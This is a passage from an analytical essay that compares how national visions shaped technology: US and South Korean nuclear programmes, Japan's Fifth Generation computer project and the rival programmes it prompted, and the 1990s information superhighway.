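| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 19.8% |

US reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Of the 124 cancellations, 53 came before 1979. After the accident, the United States licensed 51 more reactors, and nuclear power's share of the country's electricity kept rising for more than a decade.

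South Korea had one operating reactor at the time of the accident. In early April 1979 its national newspapers ran several articles on whether the country's plants were safe, but the programme continued. Eight more reactors opened by the end of 1989, when nuclear power supplied about half of the country's electricity. In April 1987, a year after Chernobyl, South Korea signed contracts for another two, at Yŏnggwang. Their safety became controversial in the National Assembly in 1988, and the science ministry invited experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency to assess it independently. Construction began the following year.

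The two countries therefore did diverge in the 1980s, but mainly because American reactor orders had collapsed by 1975. An explanation of the difference in reactor construction has to start with the early 1970s, before any American power reactor had had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

### Why American orders stopped

Utilities order power stations about ten years ahead, so they depend on forecasts. According to EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), until 1972 they expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, which would double the need for power stations in a decade. The oil embargo of 1973 raised electricity prices and slowed the economy, and by the early 1980s regional forecasts had fallen to between 1.8 and 4.2 percent a year. By the end of September 1974, utilities had already deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to an account in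 the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*.

The EIA study also examined why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, using state regulators' written decisions and the utilities' own explanations. Weaker demand was a reason in about half of the cases. Difficulty raising money was the only reason for 5 cancellations and contributed to 39 more. Utilities blamed changing or uncertain regulation in 37 cases, though never as the sole cause, and said in 18 that another source of power had become cheaper. State authorities blocked six reactors. Companies had an incentive to blame regulators or the economy for their own mistakes, which the study partly acknowledges by checking the stated reasons against industry data. Those data support demand and finance well as reasons. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by the General Accounting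 Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, also names demand, finance and slow regulation, along with construction problems and doubts about whether nuclear power was acceptable.

The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman have argued for years that the Three Mile Island accident gets too much of the blame for American reactor cancellations. In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) say that 40 percent of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Their earlier essay, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, shows that by 1975 utilities had 35 percent more capacity than they needed at peak demand, compared with the normal 15 to 20 percent. Interest rates then peaked near 20 percent in the years around 1980, which was ruinous for projects that took ten years to earn anything. Companies had also created some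 of their own difficulties by starting some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

The opposing view is that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was the main reason the American nuclear industry declined. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that costs soared for reactors under construction that year, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building as a result. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) likewise argue that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the fleet's growth. Costs did rise. A chart in the American Enterprise Institute's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows that the reactors under construction at the time took roughly 13 to 17 years to build and cost up to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. These are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest as if the plant were built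 in one night, so high interest rates can't directly explain the rise.

Stricter regulation after the accident therefore probably made unfinished reactors much more expensive, and utilities might otherwise have completed some of those they abandoned. Koomey and Hultman accept part of this. But the accident can't explain the collapse in orders four years earlier, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. With so much spare capacity and such expensive loans, orders seem unlikely to have recovered in the 1980s. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, called nuclear power an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider".

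The industry's ownership structure made these problems worse. Privately owned companies supplied about three-quarters of American electricity, and state commissions set the prices they could charge. The 100 cancelled reactors were spread over 56 sites. A company with falling profits, a nervous commission and one half-built reactor had little reason to continue for the sake of a national vision. Owners sometimes stopped work even after spending heavily. OTA describes a reactor in Washington State that its owners put off indefinitely when it was 60 percent complete and had cost $2.1 billion.

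### Why South Korea kept building

Almost every condition that stopped American orders was reversed in South Korea. Electricity use nearly tripled in the 1980s. A single state utility, the Korea Electric Power Corporation, ordered the plants, could borrow with government backing and could repeat the same design. The country had no domestic oil or natural gas and only poor coal, so after the 1973 oil shock nuclear power was attractive for ordinary economic reasons, since its fuel was cheap to import and easy to store.

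The decline of the American nuclear industry also helped South Korea's grow. With no orders at home, American reactor manufacturers needed foreign buyers, and South Korea could bargain for loans and training. Tim Shorrock, who edited the magazine *Multinational Monitor*, argued in 1982 that American taxpayers had put $2.5 billion into Westinghouse's Korean sales through the Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances exports. The two countries are therefore less than ideal for comparison, because their nuclear programs were not independent.

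Research on reactor costs gives South Korea a further reason to continue. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose much more slowly in most other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs leave out interest and that the study uses data selectively. Interest matters less for South Korea, where construction has been quick, but independently verified cost figures for the country are largely missing, so its costs may have fallen by less than the study reports. Even flat costs would have given the Korean utility an advantage over American companies.

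A comparison of Japan and South Korea that Benjamin Sovacool co-wrote identifies six conditions that favoured nuclear power at the start: a state that guided the economy, central energy planning, campaigns that tied technology to national revival, faith in technical experts, suppression of political challenges and weak civic activism. The campaigns are a sociotechnical imaginary and the other five conditions are rival explanations, but the study doesn't show how much the campaigns added to them. Because both countries expanded nuclear power, the comparison can't show whether a country with the same planners but no campaigns would have built less. South Korea's later history casts doubt on the last two conditions. The dictatorship ended in 1987 and civic activism grew quickly, but reactor building continued, and only waste sites became much harder to impose.

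### What the visions explain

In South Korea, the vision came before the policy, as public figures were calling for national reconstruction through science long before the government bought a reactor. The United States fits this sequence less well. Eisenhower gave his speech after the first commercial project, and containment as Jasanoff and Kim describe it developed over decades through statutes and court rulings, while the industry was already growing.

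The evidence for the visions is strongest on specificity. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required approved evacuation plans before licensing. After protests over a proposed waste facility on Anmyŏn Island, South Korea's commerce ministry established an organisation for "atomic energy awareness" in 1992 to calm public concern. The American government tightened control of the technology while South Korea's promoted it, as Jasanoff and Kim's account would predict. The contrast isn't perfect, since South Korea had also founded a separate nuclear safety institute in 1990, and an accident calls for new rules more than a protest does. The Korean government's insistence on learning to design reactors also fits a vision of development better than a need for electricity, which it could have met by buying finished plants.

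The visions explain least where following them would have required a sacrifice. South Korean governments gave up little that can be measured by choosing nuclear power, because the alternatives were mostly imported fuels. American utilities abandoned reactors as soon as demand and financing became unfavorable, and the federal government did not pay them to continue. Demand, finance and ownership therefore explain most of the difference in the number of reactors built. The visions more plausibly influenced how each government dealt with safety, opposition and domestic technology.

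### France and Austria

Like South Korea, France had a state utility and little fuel, but it didn't share South Korea's vision of catching up with richer countries. President Charles de Gaulle supported the gas-graphite reactor, the national symbol in Gabrielle Hecht's history, even though the state utility had come to prefer a cheaper American type. A few months after he resigned in 1969, his successor, Georges Pompidou, dropped the French design. The vision had steered the choice of reactor for some years, but only until the president changed. After the oil shock, France built dozens of reactors descended from the American design, and officials presented those as a national achievement too. Nuclear power eventually supplied about three-quarters of French electricity. That France and South Korea both built so much in pursuit of different visions suggests that a strong state utility and a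 lack of fuel mattered more than the vision to the size of the programme.

Austria's experience suggests that these conditions are not enough on their own. Its utilities were mostly publicly owned, and by 1978 they had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf. In a referendum that November, 50.5 percent of voters rejected starting it, and parliament then banned nuclear power. This refusal became part of the national identity that Ulrike Felt describes in her chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*. The vote is poor evidence of a shared vision, since the country split almost evenly and some people voted no to embarrass the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, who had campaigned for the plant. The vision seems to have grown out of the result, and Chernobyl then made the refusal look wise. The vision more plausibly influenced what came later, since Austria never started the completed plant. Plentiful hydroelectric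 power made that decision easier for Austria than it would have been for South Korea.

### Policy reversals up to 2026

The US vision for nuclear power became much more ambitious in May 2025, when President Trump signed executive orders that aim to raise capacity from about 97 gigawatts to 400 by 2050, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report*. EIA's *U.S. nuclear industry* lists 94 reactors in March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years. They produced 17 percent of the country's electricity in 2025. The newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in April 2024. EIA's baseline projection for 2050 is about 99 gigawatts, roughly the current capacity. That projection may prove too low, but the gap of some 300 gigawatts is a reasonable measure of how much capacity the vision would have to add beyond it.

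Owners are meanwhile extending the lives of old reactors, several of which now have permission to run for 80 years. They also plan to restart two closed reactors, including the undamaged one at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane energy centre. Restarting it is far cheaper than building a new reactor, so a utility could favour it without believing in the target of 400 gigawatts.

South Korea offers a better test, because its governments have changed their stated vision while the same state company has run the reactors. President Moon Jae-in, elected in 2017, promised to phase out nuclear power over several decades in favour of renewable energy. He cancelled planned reactors, including two at Yeongdeok on the east coast. He also suspended two that were already under construction and let a citizens' panel decide whether to finish them. About 60 percent of its members voted to do so, and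 the government completed them. Moon's policy therefore stopped reactors that were still being planned, but lock-in probably protected those already begun. President Yoon Suk Yeol dropped the phase-out after taking office in 2022.

Lee Jae Myung, who became president in 2025, belongs to Moon's party but has not reversed nuclear policy again. In June 2026 the state nuclear company again chose Yeongdeok, according to World Nuclear News' *Sites selected for Korean nuclear new build* (2026). It will build two large reactors there and a small one in Busan, under a national plan that runs to 2038. In July, Lee Jae-young reported for the Yonhap news agency that senior officials were discussing more reactors than Yoon's government had planned (*Government goes beyond reversing the nuclear phase-out*, 2026). On 29 November the president said that his government would build the reactors in the plan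 and might consider others if conditions allowed, while continuing to expand renewable energy, according to Edaily's *President Lee leaves open the possibility of additional reactors* (2026).

Demand for electricity is the obvious explanation. Samsung and SK hynix plan a large group of chip factories in the south-west, and Nam (2026) reports in *Gov't rush on new nuclear power plants for chip cluster unrealistic* that the government turned to nuclear power because demand was outpacing renewable capacity. A defender of Jasanoff and Kim could answer that "atoms for development" predicts exactly this, reactors for the nation's leading export industry. That reply is fair because they described the vision in 2009, before any of these reversals, and didn't add it afterwards to save the theory. Both explanations predict more reactors, so we can't use Lee's decisions up to November to choose between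 them.

South Korea's next decision on reactors might show whether a national vision steers its energy policy. The government said in August that it would decide by the end of the year whether to build more reactors for the new industrial projects, and that it might also consider a gas-fired power station in Gwangju, according to Seoul Shinmun's *New reactors and gas plants to be settled within the year* (2026). A gas plant takes a few years to build, while a reactor usually takes more than ten from the decision to the first electricity. If the government chooses reactors that can't be ready when the factories open over gas plants that could be, demand alone will not explain the choice. Climate targets and the price of imported gas could still explain it without a national vision.

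## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the rival programmes they prompted

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told an international conference in Tokyo that it planned to develop computers that could reason, in what it called the Fifth Generation project. By 1984 the United States, Britain and the European Community had each begun their own computing programmes, with budgets that totalled about seven times what Japan eventually spent. Unlike the nuclear cases, which concerned a country's influence over its own policy, the project is a test of whether one country's vision can change what other countries spend, as people usually assume when they speak of a technology race.

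### The society of the 1990s

Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo led the committee that studied the idea from 1979, and Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and other manufacturers supplied many of its members. The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body supported by government and industry, published the findings in its *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981). The report starts with Japan's social and economic needs. Factories had become far more productive, but farms, fisheries, distribution and public services had not. The committee expected intelligent computers to close this gap, save energy and help a rapidly ageing country cope with the cost of medicine and welfare. Japan had little land or oil but a well-educated workforce, so the committee wanted to cultivate information as a resource "comparable to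 food and energy".

The committee also argued that Japan, now an economic power, should stop playing "catch-up" and set its own goals. Leadership in computing would fulfil a duty to other nations and give Japan "bargaining power". The committee was thus describing a desirable society and a technology that would bring it about, and a ministry backed both. Its members were mostly professors, engineers and company managers, so it is less clear that the Japanese public shared this vision. On that evidence, it was a vanguard vision with unusually strong official support.

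The new computers would use logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules instead of a sequence of steps, and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is a parent of Kenji and Kenji is a parent of Yumi, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. When asked for Yumi's grandparents, the computer applies the rule backwards. It looks for a parent of Yumi, finds Kenji, then looks for a parent of Kenji and finds Aiko.

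A practical problem may need millions of such inferences, and the computers of 1981 were slow at them because engineers had designed those machines mainly for arithmetic. The committee proposed parallel hardware, in which many processors work at once. If the computer knows both of Yumi's parents, one processor can search for the mother's parents while another searches for the father's. By the end of the project, the committee wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a typewriter that took dictation, and a program that played the board game Go at a level it called grade 1.

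### How foreigners read the plan

Not all the foreign guests in Tokyo saw the project as a threat. JIPDEC (1982) printed the closing panel discussion, which included C. Read, an adviser to Margaret Thatcher on information technology. Read attacked the project's social aims as narrowly economic. He feared that workers who lost their jobs in services would have no other work to move into, and he would support the project only if others studied the technology's uses alongside the engineering. The French mathematician J.-L. Lions agreed with most of the goals but asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would see all the results.

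Another guest, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, was the leading advocate of expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists. MITI's planners had consulted him and drawn loosely on his work, so the Japanese vision was partly American. According to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018), Feigenbaum praised the project in Tokyo, then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, had to dominate the knowledge industry. They warned that America risked becoming "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" unless it mounted a large project of its own, which they called essential to national defence.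 A 1984 newspaper review, *Computers that think in Japanese?* (Birss), described the book as "a call to arms".

Garvey attributes the campaign to the state of AI research. In the 1950s and 1960s its leaders had promised far more than they could deliver, and the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, had cut their grants. With promises no longer enough to raise money, Feigenbaum could still raise it by warning of a threat from Japan. In a review of the book at the time, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum pointed out that American researchers had made nearly identical claims for their own machines in 1958.

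The project did have commercial ambitions, though Feigenbaum and McCorduck exaggerated them. MITI's advisers expected their designs to become the core computers of the 1990s, and they listed meeting international competition among the project's purposes. Garvey is therefore too generous to MITI in considering the threat empty on the grounds that the project consisted of basic research and included no plans for commercial products. JIPDEC had recommended public relations work to "avert misconceptions" abroad.

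### The rival programmes

| Programme | Ran | Budget | First official step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1993 | ¥54 billion, or about $417 million | Study committee, 1979 |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–1990 | £350 million, or about $500 million | Government committee, 1982 |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | 1983–1998 | $1.5 billion for the first five years | Approval of a pilot phase, December 1982 |
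| Strategic Computing Initiative (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | DARPA's plan, October 1983 |

The Japanese figure comes from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), which converts it at 130 yen to the dollar. At the 1982 exchange rate, the same sum would have been worth only about $220 million, so the gap between Japan and its rivals may have been even wider than it looks.

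Britain's programme had the clearest link to Japan's. Japan had invited Britain to take part, and the Department of Industry sent a delegation of academics, civil servants and business people to the Tokyo conference. The government then appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, and the committee's report led to a programme in which companies and universities did research together. The state paid £200 million and industry paid the rest.

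ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, paid half the cost of projects that joined companies from different member states. The European Commission justified it by citing competition from America and Japan. In the United States, DARPA justified the Strategic Computing Initiative by its military uses, and promised the army a self-driving vehicle, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots and the navy a battle management system. Thirteen American companies separately formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which an engineering magazine called the "most direct business counter" to Japan.

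### Did Japan's plan move the money?

Garvey (2020), in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, writes that Japan's announcement "sparked a global AI arms race", and compares that race with the present rivalry between the United States and China. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, writes that the United States "followed suit". Both accounts fit the evidence on timing, the first of the five tests of steering, because every rival programme took its first official step after October 1981.

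Feigenbaum and McCorduck published their book in 1983, after Britain had set up its committee, ESPRIT had begun its pilot phase and MCC had its founding companies. The British edition, which the electronics manufacturer Sir Clive Sinclair endorsed as "essential reading", came out in 1984. Among the government programmes, only the American one could have owed its start to the book. Feigenbaum later said that it had "a huge influence" there because it won over congressional staff. He had reason to overrate his own book, but his claim was specific, and those staff worked for the people who controlled DARPA's budget. The American budget may have helped to enlarge ESPRIT's main phase, but European ministers had approved the pilot ten months before DARPA published its plan, which counts against Garvey's suggestion that the budget inspired ESPRIT.

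Each government had its own reasons to spend more on computing. DARPA had funded computing research since the early 1960s, and the Reagan administration was raising military spending quickly. British concern about microprocessors went back at least to a 1978 BBC documentary, and by 1981 Britain's main computer manufacturer, ICL, was negotiating with Fujitsu to survive. The most serious alternative explanation for the rival programmes is the success of Japanese industry itself. Japanese firms were by then selling most of the world's newest memory chips, and governments in Washington, London and Brussels could all have reacted to those sales at the same time, without considering machines that reason.

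Fear of Japanese chips explains the rival programmes' work on chips better than their work on machine reasoning. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill had led to deep cuts in AI research in the 1970s. The Alvey committee reversed this and made "intelligent knowledge-based systems" one of its main subjects, alongside chips, software and interface design. Expert systems were becoming fashionable in America anyway, which may account for part of the change. But the British delegation had just spent four days in Tokyo listening to lectures on knowledge processing, and the committee's choice of subject matches those lectures closely enough to be some evidence that Japan's vision steered British plans. The American evidence for steering is weaker. DARPA called its subject "new-generation computing", echoing the name of the institute that ran the Japanese project, but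 the armed forces would have wanted self-driving vehicles and battle management whatever Japan did.

These governments gave up little by responding, since the money went to companies, universities and agencies that already wanted it. ESPRIT continued for five years after the Japanese project ended, so it can't have depended on the Japanese threat for long. Japan's plan probably determined when Britain acted, and probably increased AI's share of the money in Britain and the United States, but much of the spending on chips and military computing would likely have happened anyway.

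### What Japan built

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in April 1982 to run the project. ICOT employed around 100 young engineers, many on three-year assignments from the computer companies. By 1992 they had built several parallel inference machines, one with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a logic programming language called KL1. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes the resulting system as the world's most powerful for processing symbols rather than numbers. A theorem-proving program ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, which is close to the maximum possible speedup.

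Most of the foreign experts who evaluated the project in 1992 admired it. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, wrote that its scientific success "is not to be disputed", and Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism. They also had a stake in this kind of research. Gallaire had directed a similar laboratory in Europe. Shapiro (1992), who designed logic programming languages, joked that the evaluation workshop looked like psychological warfare by a "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials present. Speaker after speaker had urged the officials to keep the institute open.

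Shapiro's verdict is more useful because it goes partly against his interests. He judged that ICOT had reached its technical goals and raised Japan's standing, but that its applications showed only that logic programming was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. He and others had hoped in 1982 that commercial uses would be well under way by then, but they were not. He blamed the short time left for applications and, more importantly, that ICOT's staff had developed them in an artificial setting instead of leaving the work to people who needed the results. Some speakers thought the heavy investment in hardware had been a mistake, and nearly everyone agreed that software which ran only on ICOT's machines had reached too few people. Meanwhile, ordinary processors had become so fast and cheap that few customers had reason to buy a special machine for logic.

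The 1990s society that MITI's committee had pictured did not arrive either. ICOT listed a legal reasoning system and work on genetic data among its achievements, but no translator with a 100,000-word vocabulary and no typewriter that took dictation. Computers learned to translate, take dictation and play Go at a high level mostly after 2010, using neural networks trained on large amounts of data rather than rules of logic.

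### Moving money and delivering the technology

A vision can redirect money and still fail to produce the technology it pictured, because no ministry can guarantee that engineers will be able to build it with the chosen method, budget and schedule. MITI's vision clearly affected what a hundred engineers did for a decade, since no company was likely to pay for so much basic research on logic machines. The plan was therefore more than rhetoric, because it steered funding even though the translation machines it pictured never appeared.

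The opposite mistake is to treat getting funded as success. Garvey quotes a participant at a conference on the Strategic Computing Initiative who called it a success already, because "We've got the money." He also complains that American commentators declared the Japanese project a failure but never judged the programmes launched in response by the same standard. Those programmes also did poorly by that standard. DARPA's self-driving vehicle could follow a road only slowly, and in the late 1980s the agency cut the AI part of the initiative and turned towards faster general-purpose computing. In 1990, the year Alvey ended, STC sold 80 percent of its subsidiary ICL to Fujitsu, so the programme did not save ICL as an independent British manufacturer. ESPRIT did not revive Europe's computer manufacturers either.

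The programmes did leave behind experienced researchers and institutions. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, another of the 1992 assessments, criticises MITI for forcing ten years of basic research into the fixed phases and milestones of an industrial project, but credits the project with bringing Japanese researchers into the international community and sending staff back to their companies with research experience. MITI released the software free and paid for two more years of work to move it to ordinary computers, and a successor body continued until fiscal 1998, according to the FGCS Digital Archive.

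Some of the most durable results were outside Japan. Sweden founded an institute of computer science in 1985 in response to ICOT, and the institute's version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, was still receiving updates in 2023. ESPRIT led to a larger European research programme in 1999 and made cross-border projects routine. Machine vision researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, whom DARPA had funded, kept working after the military vehicle project ended, and in 1995 their car steered itself for most of a drive across the United States.

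## The information superhighway and the internet that was built

In the early 1990s, American politicians, cable and telephone companies, and the internet's existing users all expected a network that would bring information into every home. They disagreed about who would own it, what it would carry and how much its users could do without permission. Because these visions competed over one technology in one country, the internet that was eventually built shows which parts of each survived.

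### Three pictures of one network

Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, campaigned for a public research network. Gore (1991), in his *Statement of Senator Al Gore*, promised a Senate subcommittee that the network would connect more than a million people at more than a thousand colleges, laboratories and hospitals. It would grow out of the NSFNET, one of the internet's main backbones, the high-capacity lines that join smaller networks. According to the National Academies, IBM, the telephone company MCI and the non-profit Merit ran this backbone under an agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF). Gore liked to compare the new network with the interstate highways, which the public had paid for. His father, also a senator, had helped pass the law that created them.

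Cable and telephone companies instead expected interactive television, which Kim (1999) describes in *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks* as hundreds of channels, films on demand, shopping and banking, all delivered to the television set over a company's own lines. The companies thought this was a more solid basis for the highway than the internet, whose growth looked anarchic. They also had the wires. In *The Role of Cable Television in the NII*, Bailey and Chiddix (1997) wrote for the cable industry that more than 11,000 cable systems passed over 97 percent of the homes in the country. Warner had already tried a two-way cable service in Columbus, Ohio, in 1977, and Surman, in *Wired Words*, finds much the same hopes in the "cable revolution" of 1968 to 1974 as in the highway talk of 1992 to 1995.

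The people already on the internet pictured an open network that its users would run themselves. Flichy, a French sociologist of media, points out that the computer scientists who designed the network were also its main users for nearly 20 years. Students added Usenet, a system of discussion groups with no owner, in 1979, and hobbyists and veterans of the Californian counterculture joined later. Kim calls such a network "lateral" because its users exchange information as equals. In a "vertical" network, such as broadcasting, the operator controls access and decides in advance which services people can have.

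Of the three visions, only the official one acquired laws, budgets and a federal task force, so only it clearly became a sociotechnical imaginary. Interactive television and the open network were vanguard visions, though the cable companies had far more money than Usenet users.

Flichy (2007), in *The Internet Imaginaire*, makes the stronger claim that shared visions led designers, businesses, politicians and individuals to adopt this technology rather than another. He uses "imaginaire" for any collective vision that accompanies a technology, a looser sense than Jasanoff and Kim give "sociotechnical imaginary". In his account, the highway began as a technical utopia. Politicians then won companies and civil society groups over to it, and the resulting consensus made it easier to open telecommunications to competition. By that stage, he argues, the utopia had become a political ideology.

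In a review of *The Internet Imaginaire*, Flyverbom (2007) doubts that the evidence can show such effects. Flichy relied on early histories of the internet and on articles in *Wired*, a magazine for enthusiasts, which left out gloomier visions of surveillance and unequal access. These sources can show what promoters hoped for, but not what a senator or a telephone company would have done without those hopes.

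Mosco's history follows three myths about cyberspace: that it would end distance, that it would end politics, and, in Wegenstein's summary, that it would transform time and human experience. People attached these myths to interactive television as readily as to the internet, so the myths help explain the excitement about networks in the 1990s, but not why the internet prevailed over interactive television.

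### Public money and private lines

In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed the *High-Performance Computing Act*, which Gore had introduced. Its drafters, still concerned about Japan, warned that foreign competitors were challenging the American lead and ordered a study of whether Japan had kept a 1990 agreement on supercomputers. The act authorised about $2.9 billion over five years, including $1.55 billion for the NSF. More than half of the total came from sums Congress was authorising anyway, so the act provided for less new money than the total suggested.

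The act called for parts of the research network to carry a gigabit per second by 1996, if technically feasible. The network that the NSF opened for researchers in 1995 started at about a sixth of that speed. The planned network was already some distance from a public highway, because the act also required agencies to buy standard commercial services wherever they could, to encourage private investment and privately run networks, and to include ways of charging users.

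Gore moved further towards supporting private ownership after winning the vice-presidency. At an economic conference in Little Rock in December 1992 he argued that the government should help to build the network, and Robert Allen, the chairman of AT&T, answered that private companies should build and run it. In September 1993 a federal task force sided with Allen when it published the new administration's agenda, *The National Information Infrastructure*. Companies were already investing more than $50 billion a year in telecommunications, while the administration planned to spend $1–2 billion a year. The federal share included $1 billion requested for the computing programme in 1994 and another $96 million for uses in schools, hospitals, libraries and factories. Officials also wanted Congress to pass a law by the end of 1994 that would open cable and local telephone markets to competition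 and give everyone affordable access.

The opening chapter, *The Promise of the NII*, described an imaginary device that combined a telephone, a television, a camcorder and a personal computer. With it, people could talk to their children face to face, watch a replay of a game or find the cheapest groceries. A later passage expressed the hope that users would create new services and "electronic communities" without waiting for the network's operators to offer them. The Congressional Research Service (1994) noted that the plan covered equipment ranging from fax machines to satellites, to be connected in a "technologically neutral" way. A cable executive and a Usenet enthusiast could both read this vision as a description of the network they wanted. That probably helped Gore gather support, but it also means the official vision can't explain why one design beat the other.

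### The backbone and the Telecommunications Act

The NSF had restricted the NSFNET to research and education, and commercial providers had built backbones to carry other traffic. In May 1993, four months before the administration published its agenda, the NSF invited bids for a new arrangement in which companies would run competing backbones and exchange traffic at agreed points. It shut down the old backbone on 30 April 1995. Companies already owned the lines, so the NSF privatised the service by ending its payments rather than by selling a public network. The regional networks that had used the old backbone bought connections from commercial providers instead.

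Congress missed the deadline for a new communications law by more than a year. President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996, after the House passed it 414 to 16 and the Senate 91 to 5. The act let cable, local and long-distance companies enter each other's markets. The local telephone monopolies had to lease parts of their networks to rivals, and the regional Bell companies could sell long-distance calls to their own customers only after opening their local markets. Schools and libraries became entitled to discounts, funded by a levy on telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later set the discounts at 20 to 90 percent and capped their total at $2.25 billion a year.

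The act contained little about the internet itself. Its best-known internet provision, Section 230, protected online services from most liability for what their users posted and set a policy of keeping the internet's market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The act also made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but the Supreme Court struck down that part in 1997.

### Orlando and the web

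Time Warner planned to open its Full Service Network to 4,000 homes near Orlando, Florida, in April 1994, but postponed it. The Los Angeles Times, in *Time Warner Delays Information Superhighway Test* (1994), took the delay as a sign that the superhighway might take much longer to build than predicted. At the launch that December, executives demonstrated the network by ordering and pausing two films, buying a pair of caps and playing gin rummy against a family across town. Six months later the network had 62 homes. It reached 4,000 in mid-1996, and in 1997 Time Warner announced that it would close the network. *Time*, a magazine that the company owned, mocked it as a very expensive way to order pizza.

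The telephone company Bell Atlantic did no better. It had planned 384 digital channels and various interactive services for Dover Township, New Jersey, but by 1997 had cut the system back to ordinary cable television.

Cost alone was probably enough to end the Orlando trial. *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later* (2004), a Next TV article by a former Time Warner executive, says that each home's terminal cost nearly $5,000 and that the company could never have extended the system economically beyond those 4,000 homes. A commercial version would have been cheaper. Florida Trend's *Business Beat* reports a late 1994 estimate of about $1,200 per household, or some $115 billion for the country's 97 million households. That was more than twice the telecommunications industry's annual investment, and few people had yet agreed to buy the services.

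Kim considers this only part of the explanation, since the companies had also designed closed systems. Customers could choose from services the operator had arranged but could not offer their own. That criticism explains why interactive television improved so slowly compared with the web, where anyone with a connected computer could publish a page and other people could immediately build on it. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the trials ended, because ordinary cable television was just as closed and made money.

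Tim Berners-Lee proposed the web in 1989 at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and in April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software. Matthew Gray, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counted 130 websites in June 1993 and about 23,500 two years later. About 14 percent of American adults were online in 1995 and roughly half in 2000. A homeowner needed only a personal computer, a modem and the existing telephone line to connect, so the network could spread before anyone had rewired the country. *The Economist* called the internet "the accidental superhighway" in a 1995 survey cited by John (2001).

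Money from the 1991 act helped pay for Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. Students and staff at a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois wrote it in 1993. The act therefore contributed to the web's popularity, though its drafters were thinking of scientists who needed supercomputers and could hardly have planned for a popular web.

The public paid for the early research and the network's riskiest years, and companies and their customers paid for most of the rest. The NSF spent about $200 million on the NSFNET between 1986 and 1995, roughly what American telecommunications companies invested in a day and a half in 1993. After 1996 those companies borrowed heavily to lay far more fibre than anyone needed at the time. Mosco argues that belief in cyberspace kept investors buying dotcom shares even after the crash had begun. The telecommunications company WorldCom filed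 for bankruptcy in 2002, the largest in American history at that point, but others could still use the fibre that had been laid.

### Europe's market-led version

European governments quickly took up the American theme. In December 1993 they asked a group under European Commissioner Martin Bangemann to recommend measures on information infrastructure. Nearly all of its 19 other members ran or had run companies, including Siemens, Philips, Telefónica and Britain's ICL. Their report, in the European Commission's *Europe and the global information society* (1994), urged Europe to rely on the market and end telecommunications monopolies, and ruled out "more public money" and subsidies. Heads of government discussed it at Corfu in June 1994 and agreed that it was up to the private sector to respond, according to CORDIS's *European Council considers Bangemann report*.

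The group was also confident about technology. It wanted Europe to begin with ISDN, a digital form of the telephone line, and then build a backbone on ATM, a method favoured by telephone companies for sending data in small fixed-size cells. It set targets for ten applications, including 10 million teleworking jobs by 2000 and "city information highways" that would bring films on demand and home shopping to as many as 40,000 households in each of up to five cities. The group gave a short passage to the internet, which then had about 20 million users. It thought the internet too big to ignore, but warned of "serious security problems" and advised Europeans to follow its evolution closely.

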